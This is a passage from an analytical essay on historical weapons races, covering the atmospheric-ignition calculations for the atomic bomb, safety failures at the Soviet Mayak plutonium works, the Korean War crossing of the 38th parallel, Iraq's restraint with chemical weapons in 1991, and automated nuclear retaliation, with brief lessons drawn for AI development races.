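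Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the calculation. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalls finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller of this. According to Nautilus's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and said he would not have bothered to make the trip.

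Bethe (1946) later explained the physics to the public. A bomb contains a lot of inert material, so it heats the surrounding air to only about 1 million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in a star, the fusion of hydrogen with carbon takes millions of years, about a hundred trillion times too slow for an explosion. Stars stay hot because radiation escapes from them slowly, whereas the small volume of air heated by a bomb loses its energy almost at once. Fusion in the air could keep going only if it produced energy faster than radiation carried it away, or if the bomb heated an enormous volume of air at the same moment.

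Teller had meanwhile put another physicist, Emil Konopinski, on the problem. In August 1946 the two of them and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided hard enough. Even on those assumptions, the hot air always lost energy faster than the reactions supplied it. Their one worry was that the margin shrank at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then planned could reach. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, three in 1945 and two in the Pacific in July 1946.

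Stafford and colleagues open their paper on technology races with the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They write that the physicists worried about this until the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, and that fear of a German bomb was part of the reason they built one anyway. But Bethe told Horgan that ignition never occurred to him at the test, and that he was worried a part he had helped to design would fail. Enrico Fermi did take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe describes this as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

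If most of the physicists thought the risk was zero, the test is poor evidence of how much risk they would have accepted. The check they made beforehand does show that people racing an enemy they dreaded could still examine a danger. But it needed only a few physicists and some arithmetic, and it delayed nothing. A precaution that set the bomb back by a year would have tested their caution much more.

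### Compton's limit of three in a million

The best-known claim about how much risk the project would tolerate comes from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about him in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus's retelling of her article, he had decided that work should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculations put the chance below that limit.

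The number is doubtful. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and describes it as the result of the calculation rather than a limit set beforehand. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, because the physics made ignition impossible and gave no probability. Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

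Compton's remark about the Nazis has a better source, his own memoir. Recalling his talk with Oppenheimer, he wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. This puts him below 1 on the enmity scale, where 1 means that the rival's victory is as bad as a shared disaster. But he was writing fourteen years after the conversation, when the Nazis had lost and the atmosphere had not caught fire, so the choice no longer had any consequences.

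Someone could share Compton's ranking and still accept a large risk. Suppose having the bomb would have cut the chance of a Nazi victory from 10% to 5%. A person with an enmity of 0.5 would then accept a 2.6% risk of extinction, according to the threshold formula used earlier. A limit of three in a million would require an enmity of about 0.00006, which means treating extinction as about 17,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. Compton may have thought it was that much worse, since extinction would also destroy every later generation. More likely, he meant that the risk had to be negligible, and either he or Buck put a number on it.

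No calculation could have shown that the project met such a limit. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that secrecy ruled out outside review and that the physicists had reason to want a reassuring answer. He compares their work with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, where scientists at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would stay inert. It reacted, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. If the argument that the atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and one such mistake in a thousand would have hidden a real danger, the risk would have been ten in a million. Later calculations have confirmed that Bethe was right, but in 1945 the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had made a mistake.

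Ord suggests that the project could have set up a second team to work on the problem independently, or a group whose job was to argue against going ahead. Neither would have required breaking secrecy.

Hitler apparently had a similar worry. Speer, his armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no definite answer. Speer's memoir describes Hitler as "plainly not delighted" at the idea that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Hitler still ruled most of Europe in 1942 and had a great deal to lose, so his worry fits the models, but it does not seem to have decided the course of the German programme. Nautilus attributes Germany's weak effort to its physicists, who doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war.

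### Work after the German threat had gone

Fear of a German bomb had started the American project, but eight months before the first test, the project's leaders learned that this fear was groundless. An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded by November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The New York Review of Books says the evidence came from Strasbourg, which the mission reached late that year.

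According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that the Germans would not get a bomb. They made no great effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what the British did tell them.

Germany's surrender in May 1945 did not slow the Americans down or even start an argument, and the Trinity test took place ten weeks later. This suggests that the race with Germany was not what kept them in a hurry.

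Joseph Rotblat, the scientist best known for leaving, was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He had joined because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he says he began to doubt the German threat soon after he arrived, when he saw the enormous effort the bomb required even from the United States. He stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. When he heard late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

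Later retellings simplified Rotblat's story. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British were also pushing him out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, worried that foreign scientists would take its secrets home, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Removing non-British members from the British team made life easier for its head, James Chadwick. Rotblat also warned that he had left personal matters out of his account, and his wife was still in occupied Poland.

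Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their predictions would come true. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. All these scientists had qualms, but he thought most of the rest were content to let someone else decide how to use the bomb.

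Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, says that Groves also tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings so that the scientists would keep working. Some of them may therefore have feared Germany longer than necessary, but Norris says Groves himself was convinced by the end of November or the beginning of December that there was no German bomb.

The war with Japan was the most obvious reason to continue. Few people feared a Japanese bomb, so the project was no longer in a race as the models define one. Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes the project's purpose as shifting gradually from deterring Germany to striking Japan first. Because the shift was so gradual, there was never an obvious moment to ask whether the original reason still held.

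Groves may have had the Soviet Union in mind all along. Rotblat recalled a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944 where Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies of the United States. Wellerstein finds the story plausible but a little too perfect. Rotblat made it public only in 1985, and the remark cannot be the main reason he left the project, because he stayed for another eight months.

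Heavy spending made the project harder to stop. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years of the work, compared with $15 million in the three years before. Construction made up 89% of the total cost of the largest uranium enrichment plant, so the government would have saved little by shutting it down once it was built. The managers also wanted a bomb before the war ended, so they had a reason to speed up as victory approached.

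The American case suggests that a threat can start a dangerous programme without being needed to keep it going, which is awkward for the claim about war aims. A rival that announces limited aims after the other side has built its laboratories may get little in return. The case is not a clean test, because the Americans were still at war and no longer had a competitor who might take advantage if they slowed down. It also does not measure safety directly, since they had satisfied themselves years earlier that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

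### Haste at the Mayak plutonium works

The Soviet Union had an official atomic programme from 1939, but in 1943 it employed only about 20 scientists. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. Construction of a closed city in the southern Urals began that November. The plutonium works beside it, later called Mayak, started its first reactor in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

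The historian Kate Brown found that accidents happened at the plant from its first day of work, though its official history records three in four decades. Managers saved money on training, buildings, protection for workers and radiation monitoring. Security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and procedures, and kept them ignorant of the harm the materials could do. The managers and officials were rushing to produce the first bomb cores and end the American nuclear monopoly.

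Health researchers have since reconstructed the workers' radiation doses, measured in grays (Gy). About 1 Gy received all at once can cause radiation sickness. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, the average worker received about 0.2 Gy a year or more from external sources until 1953, and some accumulated as much as 10 Gy over their careers. Workers also inhaled plutonium dust, most of all between 1949 and 1958, when they had no personal breathing protection.

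*Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* reports an average gamma dose of 0.3 Sv in 1951. That is fifteen times the annual limit of 0.02 Sv that most countries now set for radiation workers, though limits were looser everywhere at the time. Over their careers, 17% of these workers received more than 1 Sv. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, a 2026 study of 22,377 Mayak workers, reports an average total dose of 0.43 Gy and excludes 43 people because they had suffered acute radiation sickness.

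The deadline and the shortage of uranium together led to a dangerous choice in January 1949, when corroded tubes forced the managers to shut down the first reactor. The safe course was to discard the fuel inside it, but they had no second load. Workers instead removed tens of thousands of irradiated uranium slugs to sort and reuse. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, had approved this danger and, unlike the officials who had ordered Germany's rushed jet fighter, he shared it. He helped to inspect the slugs and received a heavy dose.

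People living downstream of Mayak had no say in how it disposed of its waste. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* reports that the plant released 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste, with a total activity of 2.75 million curies, into the Techa river system. Villagers drank the water and cooked with it. The waste included radioactive strontium, which collects in bone. The study follows 18,382 people who were born before 1950 and lived in the riverside villages.

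### The American monopoly and American statements

A state can react to what its rival is able to do or to what its rival says it wants to do. If it reacts only to capability, it will hurry even when the rival sounds peaceful, because it cannot rely on those statements or on the rival's next government. If it reacts to stated aims, a change in what the rival says should affect how much it hurries, even when the weapons stay the same. Only this second reaction supports the claim that declared war aims make a rival cut safety corners.

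The dates suggest that the Soviet Union was responding to American capability rather than to a change in declared aims. Stalin reorganised the Soviet programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, after the United States had built a working bomb and used it on cities, but before it had announced any new aim towards the Soviet Union.

Stalin's few recorded explanations are consistent with this. According to a second-hand account published decades later, he told Kurchatov and the munitions minister in August 1945 that Hiroshima had upset the balance of power, and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. In September 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that sole possession of the bomb created a threat, but that the monopoly could not last long. Neither remark is good evidence of what he privately thought the Americans would do, because the first is known only second-hand and he had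 reason to sound calm in public when he made the second.

American leaders were not threatening to overthrow Stalin. In October 1945 Harry Truman called the bomb a sacred trust, and in June 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Soviet officials rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to trust the American promise to give them up.

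An earlier assurance might have had a better chance. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and making it a partner in controlling the technology. Roosevelt showed some interest, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks the plan had little downside, because Soviet spies already had access to the most important secrets. The spies also told Stalin that his allies were building the bomb without telling him, and he could draw conclusions about their aims from that secrecy alone. A government's reaction to a rival's capability therefore still depends on what it believes about the rival's intentions, even if those beliefs don't come from speeches.

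The American monopoly explains why Stalin was in a hurry, but it explains less well how his officials treated people. Some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps reportedly built the Mayak complex, and the Soviet state had used prisoners this way long before it had an atomic rival. Prisoners dug the White Sea–Baltic Canal in under two years, from 1931 to 1933, and about 12,000 of them died by the official count, although no other country was competing to build a canal first.

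Ignorance is another possible explanation. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the workers' exposure to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own comparison, which shows far higher doses at Mayak than at Hanford, the American plutonium works in Washington State. Hanford had started production in 1944, under wartime pressure and with even less experience to draw on. Much of the difference must therefore come from something other than racing or inexperience. The United States was richer, and it could not simply order people to work at Hanford.

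Later safety conditions did not closely track the American threat either. About 95% of the radioactivity that Mayak released into the Techa River entered it between March 1950 and November 1951, after the Soviet test had broken the American monopoly. The Soviet Union still had far fewer bombs, so its managers remained under pressure to produce. But radiation doses at the plant fell sharply after 1953, while the American arsenal was growing faster than ever.

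## When the stated aim changed: Korea in 1950, Iraq in 1991 and 2003

The early atomic programmes give little evidence about declared aims, because the aims hardly changed during the race. In Korea in 1950, the United States widened its aim during the war, and Chinese troops were crossing the border within two weeks of the United Nations (UN) endorsing the new aim. Against Iraq, the United States fought one war to free Kuwait and another, twelve years later, to remove Saddam Hussein.

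### From restoring the border to uniting Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The UN Security Council called on it to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line that divided the two states, and two days later recommended that members help the South repel the attack and restore peace "in the area". On 29 June Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, said the United States was fighting solely to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion. The UN had wanted a united Korea since 1947, but as a political goal rather than a war aim.

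In July, while American troops were still retreating, Harry Truman asked his advisers whether General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, should eventually cross the 38th parallel. Lay (1950) circulated a draft answer, NSC 81, in *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Lay)*. It recommended pursuing unification only if this carried no substantial risk of general war with the Soviet Union or China. Under the draft, MacArthur could cross to destroy the North Korean army as long as neither country had entered North Korea in force, announced that it would, or threatened to resist him. Occupying the North would need Truman's explicit approval. According to the draft, China was unlikely to intervene because the Soviet Union probably regarded Korea as part of its own sphere of influence.

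Truman's closest advisers expected the front to settle along the 38th parallel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, called this view unrealistic and wanted operations on both sides of the line, according to Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, which reproduces the US Army's official history. Their views went into NSC 81/1, the final version of the National Security Council's *United States Courses of Action with Respect to Korea* (1950), dated 9 September. Truman approved it two days later.

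On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the invading army collapsed. A directive of 27 September told him to destroy the North Korean forces and repeated the conditions for crossing. George Marshall, the new defence secretary, privately told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically". MacArthur wanted to announce the crossing dramatically, but the Joint Chiefs told him to go ahead without drawing attention to it. Marshall noted that other UN members evidently preferred not to vote on crossing the parallel.

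The UN General Assembly voted for a broader aim in *The problem of the independence of Korea* (1950), which passed on 7 October by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions. It recommended steps to ensure stability "throughout Korea" and to set up a unified, independent and democratic government. The CIA's *Text of UN Resolution of 4 October 1950* (1950), a copy of the draft, also contains an assurance that UN forces should stay in Korea only as long as these goals required.

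The United States now aimed to destroy North Korea, which was a maximalist aim toward that country but formally a limited one toward China, since MacArthur had orders never to cross the Chinese border. The Korean case is therefore a test of how a state reacts when its rival sets out to destroy a neighbouring ally.

### China's warning and the American assurances

China objected before American troops crossed the 38th parallel. The China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported that Zhou Enlai, the premier and foreign minister, had said China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbour. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so shortly after midnight on 3 October Zhou summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar.

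The Chinese record of the meeting is in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China would *guan*, a vague verb meaning roughly "take charge of the matter". He called for an immediate end to the fighting and the withdrawal of foreign troops. He called the American government unreliable and doubted that it would feel bound by the Western foreign ministers' understanding not to cross without UN approval. When Panikkar protested that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his government would need eighteen to act on his report, Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

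The message that reached American embassies was less vague. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, reported that China would send troops if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. As worded, MacArthur's directive meant that such a threat should have stopped the advance, but it did not. American officials distrusted Panikkar, whom they considered too friendly to Beijing, and the warning came just before the UN vote, so it looked like an attempt to influence the result. On 9 October, as American troops crossed in strength, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to keep fighting if he met Chinese forces, provided he had a reasonable chance of success.

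*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) reports that even officials who doubted that China would intervene found the incoming threats and intelligence increasingly worrying, and that a small minority in the State Department was seriously concerned about crossing the 38th parallel. MacArthur was more confident, and when he met Truman on Wake Island on 15 October, he put the chance of Chinese intervention at "very little". According to minutes held by the Truman Library, another participant described the North as the first Communist-held area the Americans had entered and "a challenging opportunity". Chinese leaders did not hear this remark, but it expressed the kind of ambition they feared.

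Truman tried to reassure China publicly on 1 September, saying he did not want the fighting to spread and hoped the Chinese people would not be misled into joining it. But in June he had sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which stopped China from finishing its civil war, and in August American aircraft had strafed an airfield on the Chinese side of the border. The restriction most relevant to China's safety, that only Korean troops would operate near the frontier, was in a secret directive, so it could not reassure Beijing. Korean War Online records that MacArthur dropped this restriction on 24 October, against the Joint Chiefs' instructions. Chinese divisions were already in Korea by then, so they did not come because of his order.

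### When Mao decided

China began its preparations before the United States changed its aim. In July the leadership began assembling a border army in Manchuria, the region next to Korea, and on 5 August Mao Zedong ordered it to be ready to fight by early September. He later extended the deadline to the end of September. On 31 August MacArthur's intelligence chief estimated that China had 246,000 regular troops in Manchuria, with 80,000 reported near the Korean border.

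In *China's Road to the Korean War*, Chen (1994) argues from China's early preparations that Mao was leaning towards intervention before Inchon. In his account, Mao wanted not only a safe border but also to drive the Americans out of Korea, restore China's standing in Asia, and use the war to mobilise Chinese society behind the revolution. If so, China might have intervened even if UN forces had stopped at the 38th parallel.

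In a 1992 article on Mao's wartime telegrams, the political scientist Thomas Christensen put more weight on the crossing of the 38th parallel, arguing that the last good chance for peace came before it. Once American troops had crossed, he thought, no promise to respect the Chinese border would have satisfied Mao, who feared that an American army in North Korea could attack China whenever it chose. A telegram of 14 October supports this view. In it, Mao wrote that if the Americans stopped at the narrow part of the peninsula, near Pyongyang, Chinese troops would build up their strength for six months and then attack. Mao's fear is an example of a commitment problem, because he doubted how the United States would behave in the future, whatever it intended in 1950.

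Mao's telegram to Stalin of 2 October, one of the most important documents, exists in two versions. In the Chinese version, Mao announces that he will send troops and accepts that the United States may bomb Chinese cities and industrial centres in response. In the Russian version, printed in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 6-7*, he declines for the moment because intervention might bring open war with the United States and many of his colleagues advised caution. Historians generally think Mao drafted the Chinese version but never sent it. The Russian version may have been partly a way to bargain for Soviet help.

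In either case, China had not yet decided to intervene when Zhou met Panikkar. Many Chinese leaders opposed intervention at meetings on 4 and 5 October, but Mao overcame their doubts. He issued the order on 8 October, suspended it on the 12th after Stalin held back the air cover China had expected, and confirmed it on the 13th. He told Zhou that an enemy on the Yalu, the border river, would tie down China's north-eastern army and control the region's electricity supply. China's main force began crossing the river on 19 October.

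Mao's hesitation makes it unlikely that he would have intervened whatever the Americans did. The UN resolution probably wasn't the cause either, since Mao's explanation of 13 October was about where American troops would be. Zhou's condition, as it reached Washington, allowed South Korean troops to cross the 38th parallel, even though their government also wanted to unite the country. Zhou may have assumed that the North could hold off the South without help. But if he meant what he said, China objected more to an American army on its border than to the declared aim of uniting Korea.

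China's decision fits the idea that a state will accept more risk when it fears what a rival will do later. Mao went to war with a nuclear power without the air cover his colleagues had considered essential. In November, his commanders also rushed an army group into the mountains around the Chosin Reservoir without proper winter clothing, and about 30,000 of its soldiers suffered frostbite. China was cutting corners, but as with Germany's jet fighter, the people who made these decisions did not bear most of the risk.

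After its first victories, China widened its own aims. Its troops crossed south over the parallel at the end of December and took Seoul, and it rejected a UN ceasefire proposal in January 1951. When the UN forces recovered, the United States returned to a limited aim. In May Truman approved a policy that kept unification as a political hope but no longer as the purpose of the fighting. Armistice talks opened in July, and the war ended in 1953 close to where it had begun. The narrower aim made an agreement possible, but so did a military stalemate that left neither side with much hope of gaining more.

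### A limited war with a threat in reserve

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. Security Council Resolution 678 authorised states to use force if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. In *Statement on a Proposed Meeting* (1991), US President George H. W. Bush described the weeks before the deadline as a final opportunity for Iraq to leave. The resolution did not authorise overthrowing Saddam Hussein.

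On 9 January James Baker, the US secretary of state, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva, carrying a letter from Bush to Saddam. Fitzwater (1991) released the text three days later in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*. Bush promised that if Iraq complied fully, it could rejoin the international community and its army would escape destruction. He warned that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for unconscionable acts, including the use of chemical or biological weapons, terrorism against coalition members, and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields. He did not mention removing the Iraqi government, although he wrote that Saddam stood to lose more than Kuwait.

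Baker made that threat to Aziz in person. According to his memoirs, he said that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces, the United States would seek to eliminate the regime as well as free Kuwait. He also deliberately left the impression that the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aziz read Bush's letter and handed it back, complaining that its language was impolite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In His Refusal to Accept Bush's Letter, Aziz Invokes an Old Ploy*. He still understood the message. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, January 9, 1991* quotes him as saying that Baker's language was polite but the substance was "full of threats".

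The threat matched American policy. On 15 January Bush signed National Security Directive 54, the order for the war (reproduced by FAS). It recognised Iraq's borders and made replacing Iraq's leadership an explicit objective if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. The directive was secret at the time, as the National Security Archive's *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* notes, so Iraq had only Baker's word that this was American policy. In February officials repeated part of the threat to the press, saying that the United States would target Saddam and his ruling circle if he ordered a chemical or biological attack, according to a GulfLINK chronology (1996).

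### Warheads in a railway tunnel

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population. UN inspectors later established that it had prepared 50 chemical and 25 biological warheads for its Al Hussein missiles. It had also filled more than 150 aerial bombs with biological agents. Iraq admitted to the biological weapons only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

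Iraq dispersed the biological weapons to four sites in early January 1991 and left them there throughout the war. It hid warheads in a railway tunnel and in pits beside a canal, where they were safer from bombing. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that commanders had advance authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if the coalition attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. The inspectors pointed out in their October 1995 report that this did not rule out other uses, including a first strike.

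American troops captured a recording that complicates this account. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, published extracts in 2004. At a meeting in January 1991, Saddam asked for the weapons to be kept within reach of the men who would fire them, and named Riyadh, Jeddah and the cities of Israel as targets. He said Iraq would use the biological weapons only in great need. If his commanders could not hear his voice, they were to take the order from someone else. He therefore expected that he might be killed or cut off, and wanted the weapons to remain usable.

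An American intelligence assessment, published by The Black Vault, had concluded that Iraq wanted chemical weapons mainly to deter Israel from using nuclear weapons. This fits what Iraqi officials told the inspectors about Baghdad, but it does not explain why Saddam also chose Saudi targets.

### Why Iraq held back

Iraq fired conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but no chemical or biological ones. Hussein Kamel told UN officials in 1995 that the leadership expected nuclear retaliation. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence, said Baker's warning had been severe and effective. Both men had left the regime by then and had reason to tell Western listeners that Western threats had worked. Bush had decided not to use nuclear weapons, but Saddam could not know that.

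Saddam gave a different reason after his capture. He told a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) interrogator in 2004 that Iraq had used such weapons against Iran because Iran threatened its sovereignty, and had not used them in 1991 because the coalition posed no such threat. His account supports the idea that limited aims encourage restraint, but as a prisoner facing trial he had a strong reason to make his conduct look defensive.

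Iraq also faced practical obstacles. Coalition troops had protective suits, bombing had disrupted Iraqi communications, and the ground war lasted only about 100 hours. The warheads were crude, and many would have destroyed much of their contents on impact. But these obstacles mattered less for an attack on a city, where people had less protection and panic alone might have served Saddam's purpose.

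The oil fields complicate any explanation based on the American threat. Bush's letter had listed their destruction alongside the use of chemical weapons, yet Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. As the National Security Archive points out, the United States still chose not to replace the regime. Perhaps Saddam thought the Americans would overthrow him for gassing their soldiers but not for burning oil. That may have been a correct reading of Baker, who had made the explicit threat about chemical and biological weapons.

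The coalition also made its limited aim less clear. It bombed command bunkers where Saddam might have been, and on 15 February 1991 Bush publicly urged the Iraqi army and people to force him to step aside. Iraq still did not use its chemical or biological weapons. Saddam seems to have thought he could survive the war, and he did. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he later believed that these weapons had deterred the coalition from going further than Kuwait.

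A few weeks later, in March 1991, rebels took control of cities across southern Iraq and tried to bring down the government. The Iraq Survey Group found that the regime attacked them from helicopters with sarin-filled bombs, then switched to tear gas when the bombs worked poorly. The regime had not used chemical weapons against the coalition, which had said its only aim was to liberate Kuwait, but it did use them against rebels who meant to destroy it. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the rebels could not retaliate, and the regime had gassed Kurdish civilians in 1988, when it was in much less danger.

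### Conditional and unconditional aims

Baker's threat was a *conditional* maximalist aim, meaning one that a state will pursue only if its rival does some particular thing. An *unconditional* maximalist aim applies whatever the rival does. Both may involve the same fate for the losing government, but they give it opposite incentives.

Suppose a ruler has a 90% chance of surviving a limited war, whether or not the army uses chemical weapons. If the enemy tries to overthrow the government, the ruler's chance of survival is 10% without the weapons and 20% with them. The decision to use them then depends on how likely the ruler thinks such an attempt is.

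| What the ruler expects | Chance of survival if the ruler holds back | Chance of survival if the ruler uses the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional threat, believed (20% chance of an attempt after restraint, 90% after use) | 74% | 27% |
| Conditional threat, not believed (20% either way) | 74% | 76% |
| Unconditional aim (an attempt is certain either way) | 10% | 20% |

A ruler has a reason to hold back a weapon if the enemy threatens to destroy him only if he uses it. If the enemy intends to do this whatever he does, it has nothing worse left to threaten, except perhaps a nuclear strike, and he may use the weapon even if it improves his chances only slightly.

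The middle row shows what happens when the ruler doubts the threat. As in Pauly's assurance dilemma, the ruler must also expect some benefit from holding back, but in this example that belief need not be strong. If using the weapons would certainly bring an attempt at overthrow, the ruler does better to hold back unless the chance of an attempt is above 87.5% even after restraint. That may be why Bush's appeal to the Iraqi people in February 1991 did not cause a disaster.

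If the leader in an AI race declared that it sought permanent dominance, testing systems carefully would not save a rival from being dominated, and would probably bring that outcome sooner. A threat to move against the rival's government only if the rival deployed a dangerous system would at least reward caution. But everyone can see a gas attack, whereas the leader might not learn that a rival had skipped its safety tests until something went wrong. A rival that expects to hide its corner-cutting has little reason to fear a penalty for it.

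### Regime change as the open aim

The United States began to abandon the condition soon after the first war. Security Council Resolution 687, of April 1991, offered Iraq relief from sanctions if it gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the advocacy group Global Policy Forum, the United States and Britain announced that year that they wanted Saddam overthrown, a goal the UN's resolutions did not mention. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 the Iraq Liberation Act made removing Saddam official American policy. On the day President Bill Clinton signed it, Iraq ended its co-operation with the inspectors, which it had restricted in August.

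Iraq thus had less and less to gain by proving that it had disarmed. The declared aim cannot explain all of Iraq's obstruction, which began in 1991, when inspectors had hardly started work. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons.

By 2003 the United States openly aimed to remove Saddam Hussein from power. George W. Bush's administration argued that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, that it might give them to terrorists, and that inspections could not be relied on while Saddam ruled. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. Exile was the only concession that might have prevented the invasion, and it too would have ended Saddam's rule.

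American intelligence officials had expected this to make Saddam more dangerous. In October 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told Congress that he seemed unlikely to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons for the moment. But if he concluded that nobody could deter an American invasion, he would probably become much less constrained. One senior official thought he was quite likely to use such weapons if attacked. Iraqi generals, unlike Saddam, could still hope for a life after defeat, and Bush tried to restore a conditional threat for them by warning them to refuse any order to use these weapons.

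The 2003 invasion did not test the forecast, because Iraq had no usable chemical or biological weapons. It had secretly destroyed its undeclared weapons, mostly in 1991. UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of its declared chemical weapons, which was largely complete by 1994. The Iraq Survey Group later found only small numbers of old munitions made before the 1991 war. The absence of chemical attacks in 2003 therefore doesn't show what a desperate ruler with usable weapons would have done, and it is not evidence that maximalist aims are harmless.

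Saddam did have other destructive options, such as burning Iraq's southern oil fields or opening its dams to flood the invaders' route, but he did neither on a large scale. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured documents and interviewed Iraqi leaders for the American military, concluded in 2006 that he expected to need the oil and the dams after the war. He thought that France and Russia would restrain the United States, that the Americans would stop short of Baghdad, and that an internal uprising was the greater danger. Bush had said plainly that he would remove Saddam, but Saddam did not believe Bush could do it.

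## Automatic retaliation as an answer to threats against leaders

In 1991 Saddam Hussein improvised a way for his missiles to fire without him. The Soviet Union and North Korea made more elaborate plans to retaliate if an attack killed their leaders, and both plans involved some automation. These plans are the closest historical parallel to a state deploying a risky automated system because it fears what a rival intends to do to it.

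### Always able to fire, never firing by mistake

A nuclear force must always fire when its leaders order it to and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the *always/never dilemma* because many measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. Letting only the ruler order a launch prevents a mistaken or disloyal officer from starting a war, but it also allows an enemy to disable the whole force by killing one person. Giving many officers the power to launch reduces that weakness, but any of them might misread a crisis.

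38 North, a publication about North Korea, has compared the ways in which the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, could deal with this problem. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes five:

| Arrangement | Who fires if the ruler is dead | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order the ruler prepared in advance | Nobody reconsiders the order |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may hold back, or become a rival while the ruler is alive |
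| Delegation | Officers carry out a launch the ruler has already ordered | The ruler may give the order too early, or die before giving it |
| Pre-delegation | Officers decide once they lose contact with the ruler | Officers may fire by mistake |
| Hybrid | Officers control some short-range weapons, but not long-range ones | Officers in a few units may fire by mistake |

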